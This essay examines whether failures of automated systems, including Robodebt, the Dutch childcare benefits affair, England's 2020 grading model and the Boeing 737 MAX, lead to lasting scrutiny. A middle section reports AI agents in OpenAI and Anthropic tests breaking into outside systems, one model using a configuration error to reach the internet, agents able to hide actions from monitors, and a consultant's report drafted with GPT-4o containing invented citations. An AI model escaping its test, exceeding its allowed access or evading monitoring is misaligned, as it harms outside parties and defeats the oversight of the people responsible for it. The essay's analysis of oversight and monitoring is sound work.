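Robodebt was an Australian scheme for recovering welfare overpayments. Recipients reported their income every fortnight, while the tax office held an annual figure. If the two did not match and the recipient did not explain why, the system could spread the annual figure evenly over 26 fortnights and calculate a debt from the result.

Suppose a student earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, or A$26,000, and claimed benefits only in the other half, when she earned nothing. Averaging her earnings over the whole year would give her an income of A$1,000 every fortnight, so she would seem to have hidden income in all 13 fortnights when she claimed. Redden, Brand and colleagues (2022) point out in *Automating Public Services* that the scheme left people to prove their innocence. This student might have had to find payslips from years before.

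Recipients and journalists were publicising false debts by January 2017, about six months after the scheme's full launch, and the national ombudsman and a Senate committee investigated that year. Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard benefit appeals, ruled several times in 2017 that averaging could not prove a debt. The government did not appeal, and other recipients could not rely on the rulings because the tribunal did not publish them. The Australian Government acknowledged in its response to a public inquiry that the scheme had targeted most of its victims after early 2017. The government stopped relying on averaging alone only in November 2019, when it was about to concede a test case brought by legal aid lawyers. By then, the scheme had wrongly assessed at least 450,000 people as owing money, according to Kate Chaney's *Push for path to appeal computer determined health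 care* (2026).

In the Dutch childcare benefits affair, the tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents as fraudsters and ordered them to repay their benefits, often tens of thousands of euros. From 2013, a risk model scored applications and officials examined the ones with high scores. For a time, the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Officials, not the model, took the money back, under a reading of the law that let them reclaim a whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution.

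The national ombudsman criticised the treatment of one group of about 230 families in 2017. The government admitted that it had wronged the parents only after two more years of work by a lawyer, journalists and two members of parliament. The tax authority stopped using the model in 2020. In December of that year, the parliamentary committee that investigated the affair published *Unprecedented Injustice*, which blamed ministers, officials, parliament and judges for violating basic principles of the rule of law. The cabinet resigned in January 2021.

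This affair isn't clear evidence for relying more on human judgement. A reader could conclude that officials should have questioned the risk scores, or that officials with so much power over families needed less discretion.

England's case was much shorter. The government cancelled school exams in 2020 because of the pandemic, and teachers instead predicted each student's grade and ranked the students in every subject. Except in small classes, the exam regulator, Ofqual, largely replaced the predicted grades with grades from a statistical model. The model set each school's spread of grades mainly from its past results, then assigned those grades to students by rank. An outstanding student at a school where top grades had been rare was therefore likely to get a lower grade than her teachers had predicted. When Ofqual released the A-level results, which decide most university places, on 13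 August, about 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers' predictions. After four days of protest, the government let students have the teachers' grades instead.

| | Robodebt, Australia | Childcare benefits, Netherlands | Exam grades, England |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in use | 2016–2019 | 2013–2020 | Four days in August 2020 |
| Who exposed it | Recipients, journalists, legal aid lawyers | Parents and their lawyer, journalists, two MPs | Students, parents and schools |
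| What the government withdrew | Debts that rested on averaging | The risk model | Grades below the teachers' predictions |
| What followed | Refunds, a Royal Commission, a promised legal framework | Compensation, a parliamentary inquiry, a public register of algorithms, a new supervisor | Teachers' grades in 2021, exams again from 2022 |
| Automation by 2025–2026 | A care-funding tool that staff could not overrule | Many registered algorithms still in use | No return of the grading model, but automated fraud checks on benefits |

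The Dutch government made the broadest reforms of the three. It opened a public register of government algorithms in 2022 and made the data protection authority responsible for coordinating their supervision in 2023. Yet the scandal over one agency's model did not lead the agency that pays student grants to stop and test its own, which it used until 2023 to decide which students to check for fraud. An investigation found that these checks had indirectly discriminated against students with a migration background, and the government apologised in 2024.

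Amsterdam spent years building a model to flag welfare applications for investigation, with bias tests and outside advice. In 2023 the city tried it on real applications, found that it was still biased and did no better than caseworkers, and abandoned it. City officials knew the Dutch childcare benefits scandal well, and this is probably the clearest case of a scandal leading people elsewhere to check a system before relying on it.

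In England, the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, promised in January 2021 to trust teachers rather than algorithms with that year's grades. His promise didn't cover other automated decisions. Campaigners later obtained an internal assessment of a machine-learning tool that the Department for Work and Pensions was using to flag possible benefit fraud. The assessment found that the tool flagged some groups more than others, for instance by age and nationality. In 2025, Parliament loosened the general restrictions on decisions made solely by machines but kept people's right to ask for human intervention.

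### Why did the grading model fall so quickly?

English students received their grades on the same morning and could compare them with their classmates'. Robodebt sent notices one by one, so a recipient saw only her own debt and might well think she had forgotten some income. Managers of British post offices similarly blamed themselves for false shortfalls in the Horizon accounting software.

Students could also check the model's grades against their teachers' recent predictions. A student who expected an A and got a C could see the mismatch at once without knowing how the model worked. The Robodebt student could make a similar comparison only if she had kept her payslips. Dutch parents often could not find out what they had supposedly done wrong, because the tax authority withheld or blacked out parts of their files.

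It also helped that hundreds of thousands of students had parents, teachers and school heads to speak for them, and that universities were filling their places that week. Benefit recipients were scattered, often poor, and suspected of fraud, so it was harder for them to find defenders. The Scottish government had also withdrawn a similar set of results six days earlier, which made it hard for ministers in London to claim there was no alternative.

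The government lost little by giving up the grading model, because teachers had already done the work that would replace it. The Australian government had expected Robodebt to save more than A$1 billion. Stopping it meant giving up those savings and, once the debts proved unlawful, paying people back. All of these differences made the grading model easier to abandon, but three cases are too few to show which mattered most.

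The government went back to teachers' judgement so quickly that it had no time to test it against anything else. Because teachers' predictions are generous on average, the share of A-level entries graded A or A* rose from about 25% in 2019 to about 38% in 2020.

### What usually brings a system down?

Redden and colleagues searched for automated systems that governments in Australia, New Zealand, Europe and North America had paused or cancelled, and found 61. Authorities had imposed a ban or moratorium in advance in 18 cases, mostly on facial recognition. They had dropped three systems during development, nine after a trial, and 31 after putting them into use. About half of the 61 involved policing or the courts, and 12 were for welfare and benefits.

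The researchers recorded every factor that contributed to each decision. Most systems had more than one, so the figures add up to more than 61.

| Factor in the decision | Systems |
|---|---|
| Government doubts about whether the system worked | 31 |
| Criticism or protest by civil society groups | 26 |
| Critical media investigation | 24 |
| Legal action | 19 |
| Government concern about privacy, fairness or bias | 13 |
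| Critical review by a government body | 12 |
| Political intervention | 8 |

Governments don't always need a scandal to cancel an automated system. Doubts about effectiveness were the most common factor. The German state of Baden-Württemberg stopped using PRECOBS, a program that predicted burglaries, after asking outside researchers to evaluate it. Outside pressure still mattered a good deal once a system was in use. Governments cancelled 31 systems that were already in use, of which 17 had attracted critical media coverage and 18 had faced a government review or a legal challenge. Redden and colleagues conclude that challenging a system once it is in place takes a lot of work and resources.

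These figures can't show how often a failure leads to cancellation, because the researchers had no list of all the systems in use. Most governments did not keep one. As a rough comparison, the researchers found 33 cancellations in North America, while Schiff and colleagues cite estimates of hundreds of systems in use in the United States alone. The search also relied partly on news reports and experts' memories, so it probably missed systems that officials dropped quietly, which would exaggerate the role of the press. The researchers finished collecting cases in September 2020, soon after the grading scandal and before the worst of the Dutch one.

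The bans on facial recognition are the study's best evidence for a general reset. Thirteen American cities had rejected the whole technology, including versions their police had never bought, because of evidence that it misidentifies women and people of colour more often than white men. These decisions followed years of campaigning, and at least one later ban was relaxed. New Orleans barred its police from using facial recognition in December 2020 but allowed it for violent crimes from 2022.

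Redden and Grant's *Learning from cancelled systems* describes the A-level algorithm as a case that moved beyond education and exposed wider concerns about bias. The study also recommends that any agency planning to introduce a system examine earlier failures of similar ones and explain publicly how it will avoid them, which suggests that agencies seldom do this on their own.

Ending one system is therefore not the same as ending deference. A government can replace a model with another that its staff follow just as blindly, or it can keep a model and reduce deference by giving officials the time, information and authority to overrule it. Australia after Robodebt is a clear example of the difference.

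### What did Australia change after Robodebt?

The Royal Commission into Robodebt, a public inquiry with strong legal powers, reported in July 2023. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the commission's finding that "removing the human element, was a key factor in the harm it did". Among other reforms, the commission recommended a consistent legal framework for automated decisions (recommendation 17.1) and a body to monitor and audit them (17.2).

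The Australian Government accepted all 56 formal recommendations, at least in principle. The Department of Social Services' *Government response to Robodebt Royal Commission* says the government gave more money to the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints against federal agencies, and funded work on the legal framework. iTnews' *Gov agencies must allow investigator access to IT systems under robodebt bill* reported that the government also introduced a bill to give the ombudsman's investigators access to agencies' computer systems. But The Canberra Times' *Fine robodebt sentiments may not prevent a repeat* notes the government's admission that the recommendations alone would not prevent another such scheme, because Robodebt came from a political culture as well as a faulty calculation.

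The Australian Government's November 2024 progress update, *Robodebt Royal Commission*, already lists a recommendation on legal aid funding as implemented, but the rules on automation have taken much longer. In July 2026, iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making* reported that the government had given the attorney-general the job of developing a framework. That September, three years after the commission reported, her department was still consulting.

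Kate Chaney, an independent member of parliament, introduced her own bill to carry out both recommendations. It would make agencies disclose where they use automated decisions, require human oversight of high-risk ones, and give people a right to quick review. The Medical Republic's *No more Robodebt* quotes her warning that automation was causing problems again "as the memory of Robodebt slowly fades from this place". She was arguing for her bill, but the dates support her point about the delay.

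Meanwhile a fault in another welfare system, the Targeted Compliance Framework, was cancelling people's payments. The framework tracks whether unemployed people attend appointments and look for work, and can suspend or cancel their payments if they don't. Green Left's *Ombudsman releases scathing report on ‘Robodebt 2.0’* (2025) reports the ombudsman's finding that the system automatically and unlawfully cancelled the payments of 964 people between April 2022 and July 2024. The cancellations began before the Royal Commission started work and continued for a year after it published its findings.

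### Deloitte's report on the compliance system

The department in charge of the compliance system paid the consulting firm Deloitte about A$440,000 to review the system, and published the review in 2025. Chris Rudge, a researcher in welfare law at the University of Sydney, then noticed that the review cited works that did not exist, including a book attributed to a colleague of his on a subject outside her field. The review also contained an invented quotation from the judgment in the Robodebt test case.

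That October, Deloitte issued a corrected report, which disclosed that the firm had used a version of OpenAI's GPT-4o in preparing it. Deloitte also agreed to repay the last instalment of its fee. The department said that the substance of the review and its recommendations had not changed.

Neither the firm nor the department caught the false sources before publication, even though the report concerned the dangers of unchecked automation and both had Robodebt as an example. Knowing about one kind of automated error evidently did not prompt them to look for another. An official who has learned to distrust an automated debt calculation may not think to check the footnotes in a consultant's report.

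Rudge could catch the errors because he knew the field well enough to doubt that the book existed. Deloitte removed the false material and kept its conclusions, as Judge Wingate did in his corrected order. Keeping them may have been reasonable if they rested on other evidence, such as the firm's examination of the software. But a refund of one instalment is a mild penalty, and it does not give a department a way to check the next report.

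According to apcentre, the newsletter of a group that campaigns for people on benefits, Deloitte also said in its review that there was not enough evidence to determine whether officials were suspending payments lawfully. Correcting the citations did not resolve this more important question. At a Senate hearing in October 2025, a government senator conceded that suspensions cause harm but defended keeping them, and the department did not produce the missing evidence.

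### A tool that assessors could not overrule

In November 2025, Australia began using the Integrated Assessment Tool to decide how much help older people could get at home. A trained assessor interviews the person and enters the answers. Two algorithms then set the level of funding and the person's priority in the queue. The rules did not allow assessors to change either result, even when they thought it was clinically wrong.

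Assessors could previously override such results. According to The Medical Republic's *What are human assessors good for*, a Senate inquiry heard that the government decided to remove this power in the lead-up to the 2024–25 budget. That budget came out in May 2024, ten months after the Royal Commission had named the removal of the human element as a key factor in Robodebt's harm. The minister responsible, Sam Rae, has stressed that the tool does not use artificial intelligence. Robodebt didn't use it either, and in both systems fixed rules produced a decision that people in the agency treated as settled.

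Brown reports in *Labor backs down on irreversible age care algorithm* that the government wanted the tool to distribute funding more equitably, a defensible aim given that human assessors can be inconsistent. Preventing assessors from changing the tool's results would stop one from being more generous than another, but it would also stop them from correcting the tool's mistakes.

Many assessors had completed most of the six steps. They noticed results that looked wrong, blamed the tool, and had the training to make their own judgement, but the law required them to defer to it. One family told the ombudsman that their mother, who had a progressive neurological disease, faced a wait of ten to eleven months despite her considerable needs.

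Nobody knows how often the tool's results are wrong. More than 1,000 people asked for a review of their results, but some of them may have received the funding that the rules intended. The ombudsman's findings concern how the department designed, explained and supervised the system. According to Social Mag's *Aide à domicile*, he did not measure whether the algorithm's results were clinically sound, and he recommended an independent evaluation to do so.

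In October 2026 the ombudsman, Iain Anderson, called the department's handling of the system unreasonable and wrote that the department "may still not" understand key parts of the legal framework it had created, according to Orange City Life's *Watchdog urges human touch to veto aged care decisions*. He made ten recommendations, including a change in the law to let assessors override the algorithm. He also found that the department had not followed the Royal Commission's recommendations on transparency, according to UA.News' *Australian ombudsman calls elderly care assessment algorithm unfair*, which cites The Guardian.

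A more hopeful reading of the episode is that the response came faster than it did with Robodebt. The government took more than three years to stop averaging under Robodebt. With the aged-care tool, the ombudsman announced an investigation within six months, and the Australian Human Rights Commission publicly supported it (*Commissioners welcome Ombudsman probe of automated aged care assessments*, 2026). *Backtracking Minister promises to act on human oversight of home care algorithm* (Egan, 2026) reports that by early July 2026, eight months after the launch, the Senate had passed a bill for human override, although the government voted against it, and the minister had promised a new form of human oversight. The opposition's health spokeswoman, Anne Ruston, who sponsored the bill, accused the government of ignoring the lessons of Robodebt. The earlier scandal had not prevented a similar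 design, but it gave critics a familiar comparison and may have helped them force a faster response.

The memory of Robodebt seems to have influenced watchdogs and opposition politicians more than the officials who designed the new system. Their incentives differed, since Ruston could gain from a government failure, while a department under pressure to assess many people consistently had reasons to prefer a fixed rule. Ruston's coalition had introduced Robodebt when it was in government, which also suggests that attitudes depend partly on whether a party is in power.

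The remedy so far is narrow. EconoTimes' *Commonwealth Ombudsman Urges Human Override for Aged-Care Decisions* (2026) reports that the government expects to allow reviews of exceptional cases from January 2027. Assessors will be able to refer a result to the department, but not correct it themselves. Chaney objected that the change would cover only "clearly incorrect" results, and only in aged care. Ministers have also promised an independent review of how assessments work, due in the first half of 2027. *Australia Senate Demands Aged Care Algorithm Overhaul* (Yesil, 2026) reports that in November 2026 a Senate committee called for an immediate change in the law.

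The government also plans to use computer-guided tools to help set budgets in the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which pays for disabled people's care. UTS (2026), a commentary from the University of Technology Sydney, criticised a bill that would make these changes, arguing that it would weaken many of the protections that apply when a human makes the decision. The commentary appeared a week after parliament heard evidence about the failures of the aged-care tool. It accepted that humans do not always decide better than machines, but called on the government to choose more carefully which decisions to automate.

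## Do disasters leave lasting checks?

Robodebt reached people through individual letters, and it took years of complaints to stop it. A plane crash kills many people at once, and investigators publish what they find about the cause. If any kind of failure restores scrutiny permanently, a plane crash should.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

Two almost new Boeing 737 MAX airliners crashed, one flown by Lion Air in October 2018 and the other by Ethiopian Airlines in March 2019. The crashes killed 346 people, according to ch-aviation.

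The MAX had larger engines than earlier 737s, and in some conditions they tended to push its nose up. To counter this, Boeing added software called MCAS (Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System), which relied on one sensor at a time. When that sensor indicated that the plane was meeting the air at too steep an angle, MCAS moved part of the tail to bring the nose down. On both flights the sensor gave false readings, and MCAS repeatedly pushed the nose down until the pilots lost control.

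MCAS followed fixed rules, without AI. The pilots on both flights fought it, but the regulator, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), had deferred to Boeing's judgement of how safe the software was. The FAA lets manufacturers do part of its certification work. AVweb's *FAA Allows Boeing To Resume New Aircraft Certifications* explains that designated company employees do this work with the FAA's authority.

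The US House transportation committee reported in September 2020 that Boeing had assumed pilots would respond correctly to a false activation of MCAS within about four seconds. In a 2012 simulator session, one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds and judged the outcome catastrophic, but Boeing did not tell the FAA.

The FAA did not ground the MAX after the first crash, although officials had traced the failure partly to the software. It reminded pilots how to respond to the fault while Boeing worked on a new version of the software. In December 2018, FAA analysts estimated that without a fix the MAX could have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet. The FAA grounded the plane only after the second crash, and kept it grounded for 20 months. By then Boeing had changed MCAS to compare two sensors and to act only once each time they showed too steep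 an angle, and the FAA required pilots to train for such faults in a simulator.

In 2019 the FAA also stopped Boeing from issuing airworthiness certificates for the MAX. Each certificate confirms, at the end of production, that an individual plane is safe to operate. The FAA began issuing them all itself, and in 2022 it did the same for Boeing's 787 because of production faults.

This added scrutiny, but it would not have prevented either crash. MCAS was a flaw in the design the FAA had approved, so an inspector checking whether a MAX matched that design would have had no reason to reject it. Congress changed how designs are approved in December 2020, when it passed the Aircraft Certification, Safety, and Accountability Act. Manufacturers now have to tell the FAA about any system that can move the aircraft without a pilot's command, and the FAA has to check their assumptions about how pilots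 will react before it delegates the approval of critical new features.

The certificates did not guarantee good production either. In January 2024 a panel blew out of an Alaska Airlines MAX 9 in flight, and investigators concluded that the four bolts meant to hold it in place had been missing. The plane was a few months old, so the FAA rather than Boeing had issued its certificate. An inspector at the end of the line could not see bolts hidden behind the cabin wall. The FAA responded by capping MAX production and putting more inspectors where workers assembled the planes.

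### Handing the power back

From 29 September 2025, the FAA (2025) let Boeing issue certificates again for some MAX and 787 aircraft, with Boeing and the agency alternating weeks. After eight months of data, the FAA (2026) reported that production quality looked comparable whichever of them issued the certificates, and it let Boeing issue all of them from 20 July 2026.

The check therefore lasted between six and seven years, and the FAA chose to end it after comparing Boeing's findings with its own. That comparison is a much better reason to trust Boeing again than a period without crashes would have been. It is not conclusive, because Boeing knew about the comparison, and its staff may be less strict once the FAA stops issuing certificates in alternate weeks.

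Inspectors are supposed to use the time they save to watch critical assembly work, look for trends in production quality and assess whether employees can report problems without fear. Given the missing bolts, this may be a better use of their time than signing certificates. But it is harder for the public to follow, because a gradual drop in the number or quality of factory inspections might go unnoticed for years, while anyone can tell whether the FAA or Boeing signs a certificate.

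Despite all of this, the FAA kept the underlying arrangement. In May 2025 it renewed Boeing's general authority to certify on its behalf for three more years, starting that June. Airlines could not fly the MAX while the FAA had grounded it, but they went back to it afterwards, and American Machinist's *FAA Allowing Boeing to Certify 737s, 787s* reports a backlog of more than 4,800 orders. Airlines had few alternatives, since Airbus, the only other large maker of such planes, also had a long waiting list. They also had reason to return, because Boeing had changed the software and regulators had tested the change.

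### AI agents that left their tests

In July 2026, AI agents in an OpenAI hacking test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records and found that its Claude models had also entered outside systems during tests.

The publicity helped uncover failures that nobody had noticed. Anthropic acknowledged in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) that OpenAI's disclosure had prompted its search. U.S. Representative Casar's office pointed out in a letter to Anthropic that the search began two days after that disclosure, and that the earliest incident then known had gone undetected for about three months. In August Anthropic found an older one, from January. This fits the self-correction view's prediction that one company's failure will make others look for their own, although Anthropic began this search only after another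 company's scandal.

Both companies stopped some of their work. OpenAI said in August that it had first paused its most advanced models in research systems wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It then decided case by case what could restart, at what it called "great cost" to its research. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) and Anthropic's post of 31 August describe what happened next. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) covers a second pause in the autumn.

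| Company | Measure | What became of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Paused some training after the Hugging Face break-in | Resumed after two weeks, but held back one large run until 28 August |
| OpenAI | Paused training of its most capable models after another escape in September | Resumed on 1 October, with internet access barred |
| OpenAI | Monitors that stop unauthorised actions by agents | Extended to customers' use of its next model, Astra |
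| Anthropic | Paused outside hacking tests of unreleased models | Resumed by 31 August under new rules for testers |
| Anthropic | Paused its higher-risk training environments | Mostly resumed by 31 August, with some awaiting manual review |
| Anthropic | Monitors that block attempts to escape a test | In use for internal tests and higher-risk training |

The pauses were short, as the companies had always intended. Their length matters less than whether the work restarted with better checks, which it did in part. Anthropic had relied mostly on the setup of the test environment to contain its models. It now asks outside testers to confirm before each test that the environment is sealed, to tell the model exactly which systems it may touch, and to monitor it throughout.

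OpenAI's first round of repairs did not hold for long. Before restarting its large run, the company had reason to think its new model, Astra, was safer. In simulated tests where models could try to break into the surrounding systems instead of doing the task, its older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, tried 56% of the time and Astra never did. But within about three weeks of OpenAI publishing that result, one of its research models used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Developers still need to secure the environment a model runs in, even if the model behaves well in tests.

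OpenAI stopped training again, this time for 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. It had teams of agents attack its own research systems, and they found ways out that it had not known about. This was scrutiny, because OpenAI tested its defences instead of assuming that the earlier repairs had worked. Even so, three weeks after the restart, the research groups METR and Redwood Research reported weaknesses from a pilot review they had done earlier in the year, including one that could have let agents hide hundreds of actions from monitoring. OpenAI told them it had fixed all the weaknesses that affected the safeguards on its public products, but they had not verified this.

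Anthropic had also made a large effort before its incidents came to light. From April it moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy work and paused most new product features. By early summer most teams had met their targets and could return to their old jobs. Anthropic later wrote that this work had not covered its model tests, especially those run by outside firms, where the incidents happened. The engineers had strengthened the parts of the company that already worried them, while the January incident was in the company's records the whole time.

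### Who checks the checks?

To look for further incidents, Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models' work, more than any staff could read. A first scan for signs of internet access picked out 9.2 million records, which Claude then reviewed. The search found no other case as serious, which is reassuring, but that result depends largely on an AI system's judgement of other AI systems.

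Anthropic tested its monitors on the known incidents, and the results give a better idea of how far to trust such reviews. The monitors that block actions as they happen reliably caught this kind of behaviour. A newer set, which reads a model's reasoning afterwards, missed the most worrying incident because the reasoning led the monitor to treat the model as being in a simulation. Anthropic could discover this miss only because it already knew about the incident.

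The outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in had the same difficulty. They had six days on site and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they called significantly worse than that of human researchers. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports this while criticising OpenAI's later plans. The magazine's parent organisation is suing OpenAI, but the investigators had described the problem themselves.

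Those plans became public in November, when OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that METR, for example, will study OpenAI's largest training run, and Apollo Research will look for signs that models could secretly work against their developers. OpenAI can withhold some information from Apollo and will choose which employees Apollo's researchers may speak to. It also agreed to a narrower study than METR had proposed.

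In September, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised outside evaluators the same access as an employee. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the November agreements and praised the choice of assessors, but argued that the agreements fall short of that promise. Both points seem right, since outsiders will see more of OpenAI's work than they did before July, but under terms that the company largely controls.

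These arrangements are also temporary. Apollo's researchers will work inside OpenAI for four months, and OpenAI calls the agreements a first phase. Anthropic gave METR eight weeks to investigate its incidents, with an option to extend, and said it intended to allow as much time as METR needed. Kumari reported in mid-November, in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations*, that much of the testing still took place inside the companies.

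Governments reacted, but mostly without setting up checks of their own. California sued OpenAI in November, and its attorney general called the Hugging Face break-in one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control". The lawsuit could lead to court-ordered oversight, but it had not by the end of that month. At the federal level, OpenAI and other companies had promised independent assessments under a voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. OpenAI and Anthropic decided for themselves when to restart, whereas Boeing needed FAA approval before its planes could fly again.

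The clearest new check for customers is built into the product. When OpenAI's monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or in Codex, its coding tool, the user may have to review the action before continuing. OpenAI warned that the monitor would sometimes stop legitimate work and said it would adjust the monitor to interrupt people less. A user who has approved ten harmless actions may approve the eleventh without reading it. If OpenAI reduces false alarms, users may take the remaining ones more seriously. But if it does so by making the monitor less sensitive, the monitor will also miss more real escapes.

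### Did the public turn away from AI?

Since 2021, Pew Research Center has repeatedly asked Americans whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them feel more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally concerned and excited. The percentages come from Pew's *Americans have grown more concerned about AI over time*.

| Year | More concerned | Equally concerned and excited | More excited |
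|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
| 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| 2024 | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |
| 2026 | 52% | 37% | 9% |

Pew conducted its latest survey from 22 to 28 June 2026, before the news of the Hugging Face break-in, although it published the result in August, a month after the break-in (Pew Research Center, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026). The 52% therefore doesn't measure a reaction to the break-in, but it will be a useful baseline when Pew next asks the question. The small rise since 2025 may be chance, since the margin of error for the 2026 survey alone is 1.8 points (Pew Research Center, 2026).

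The same caution applies to *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026), a Pew report published in late October. It found that 60% of Americans were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, and that people largely wanted humans to review its work. The report also used the June survey, which was conducted before the summer's incidents. Because the public already wanted human oversight then, a similar result next year would not by itself show that the incidents had changed anyone's mind.

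YouGov asked people in Britain about AI companies in the autumn, and three in five were not fans of the AI giants (Hale, 2026, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies*). A result from one point in time cannot show a change, and disliking a company is different from doubting its product's answers.

The figures from before July do show that AI use can grow for years while concern about AI holds steady or rises. About half of American adults used AI chatbots by early 2026, up from about a third two years earlier, according to Tynes in *Pew*, a news report on the surveys. The share who were more concerned than excited hardly changed over those two years. Among adults under 30, who use these tools more than older people, that share rose from 31% in 2021 to 55% in 2026.

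General worry about AI is a poor measure of trust in its answers, because people also worry about AI for other reasons. In the June survey, 71% expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next 20 years. Someone who fears for her job because AI works well has no reason to check its output more carefully. Pew Research Center measured chatbot use in February, so its figures cannot show whether the incidents reduced chatbot use either. They do suggest that use could keep growing even if a later poll found more concern.

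### How long does a flood stay in mind?

Flood insurance, which people in the United States usually have to renew every year, provides better evidence on how long a disaster affects behaviour. Justin Gallagher (2014), in *Learning about an Infrequent Event*, tracked the number of policies in communities across the country before and after large floods. In flooded communities, the number rose by about 9% in the year after the flood, then declined steadily and returned to its original level after about nine years.

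The flood had not made the next one less likely, so people who dropped their insurance had as much reason to keep it as before. Gallagher found that the pattern fits people who forget past floods or never knew about them. News of floods elsewhere also changed behaviour. Communities that had not flooded but watched the same local television stations increased their insurance purchases by about a third as much as flooded communities did.

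If a severe flood has a 1% chance of happening in any year, the chance of getting through nine years without another is about 91% (0.99⁹), so the next flood will probably come after the extra policies have gone. The earlier model of trust gave a similar result for rare AI errors, although in that model people became less wary after a few dozen successes rather than over several years.

AI failures may fade from memory more slowly if they keep happening. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents, and each new disclosure reminds people of the earlier ones. But someone who reads about such incidents every week may come to see them as normal.

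### Rules also wear away

Federal law requires owners of homes in high-risk flood zones to buy flood insurance if they have a federally backed mortgage. Lenders have not always enforced this, but the duty remains even after a homeowner forgets the last flood. Similarly, because the FAA controlled MAX certificates, inspectors had to examine each plane in 2024 whether or not they still had the crashes of 2018 and 2019 in mind.

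Rules outlast attention partly because someone has to act to remove them. A worker can stop opening the records behind a score without permission, and nobody may notice. The FAA, by contrast, had to announce that Boeing could issue certificates again, and it gave reasons that others could dispute.

Industries can still persuade legislators to relax a rule once public attention has moved on. The 2020 law, passed while the crashes were recent, gave manufacturers two years to get new planes certified before they would have to include a modern system for alerting pilots to faults. Boeing missed that deadline for two versions of the MAX. Congress exempted them in December 2022, when complying had become expensive. As a compromise, it required Boeing to add other safety features across the MAX fleet.

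A permanent regulator can also become less strict without any disaster fading from memory. The FAA had handed more and more certification work to manufacturers over the years, and Congress encouraged it to delegate still more in a law passed in October 2018, weeks before the Lion Air MAX crash. The new checks on AI agents have a weaker basis than the FAA's because they rest mainly on company policies and on agreements lasting weeks or months, which OpenAI and Anthropic can let expire without asking Congress.

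## Are failures still noticed once people rely on a system heavily?

In January 2026, a Claude model entered an outside system, and the records sat in Anthropic's files for about seven months before anyone found them. Until then, nobody could lose trust or add a check because of the incident. People react only to the errors they notice, and they may notice a smaller share of errors as a system improves and they come to depend on it. If so, visible failures become a worse guide to how often the system fails.

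### Watching a system that seldom fails

Parasuraman and Manzey reviewed research on automation complacency and automation bias in *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010). They found that complacency sets in when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes for attention with the system they are supposed to watch. A hotline worker with an empty queue might examine every score, but with ten calls waiting she will turn first to the work that won't get done without her.

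Both experts and novices become complacent, and practice alone does not eliminate the problem. Parasuraman and Manzey also say that neither training nor instructions can prevent automation bias, in individuals or in teams. People follow wrong advice, and they also fail to act when a system misses a problem and raises no alarm. Missed alarms are especially hard to correct for because the user has no output to doubt.

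Deference to wrong advice can be reduced even if it cannot be prevented. The West Point cadets followed wrong advice less often than the public did, and bonuses with feedback helped Shaw and Nave's participants reject it more often.

Paying less attention to a reliable system is partly sensible. If a worker watched a system that fails once in 1,000 uses as closely as one that fails once in 20, she would neglect her other work. But according to slides from a talk hosted by NASA, automating more of a task helps people more when the automation works and causes them worse problems when it fails, because they have lost track of the situation. The speaker proposed making the automation's workings easier to see. That might help, though De-Arteaga and colleagues worried that hotline workers would trust such a display and stop opening the records.

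### Searching for something rare

People also miss errors while they are looking for them. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, had people search for tools among overlapping, semi-transparent photographs. People missed 7% of the tools when half of the displays contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. When tools were rare, people also decided much faster that a display contained none.

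Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, describes two likely reasons people miss targets more often when they are rare. People give up the search sooner, and they want stronger evidence before they report a target. Wanting stronger evidence also reduces false alarms. Someone checking a very accurate AI may therefore let more of its errors through but reject less of its good advice.

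The effect also appears outside the laboratory. *even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases* describes a study in which researchers slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal screening work over nine months. Radiologists there missed 30% of the cancers. When six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half the cases had cancer, they missed 12%. Rarity may not explain the whole difference, because the session also took place outside routine clinical work.

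Some targets are far rarer than breast cancer. Mitroff and Biggs, in *The ultra-rare-item effect*, analysed millions of searches from a luggage-screening game. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, players searched for 78 illegal items, 30 of which appeared less than 0.15% of the time. They spotted those 30 items 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Players also had less practice recognising the rarest items, so the gap may partly reflect unfamiliarity.

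AI errors resemble this case because they come in many kinds. A lawyer checking an AI-drafted brief has to look for invented cases, false quotations and misstated holdings, and each kind is rarer than errors overall. If she has learned to look for invented cases, she may still overlook a false quotation.

People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, but they miss fewer in total, so these results do not mean that rare errors do more damage overall. In 10,000 of Wolfe's displays, people would miss 350 of 5,000 tools at the higher rate and 30 of 100 at the lower one.

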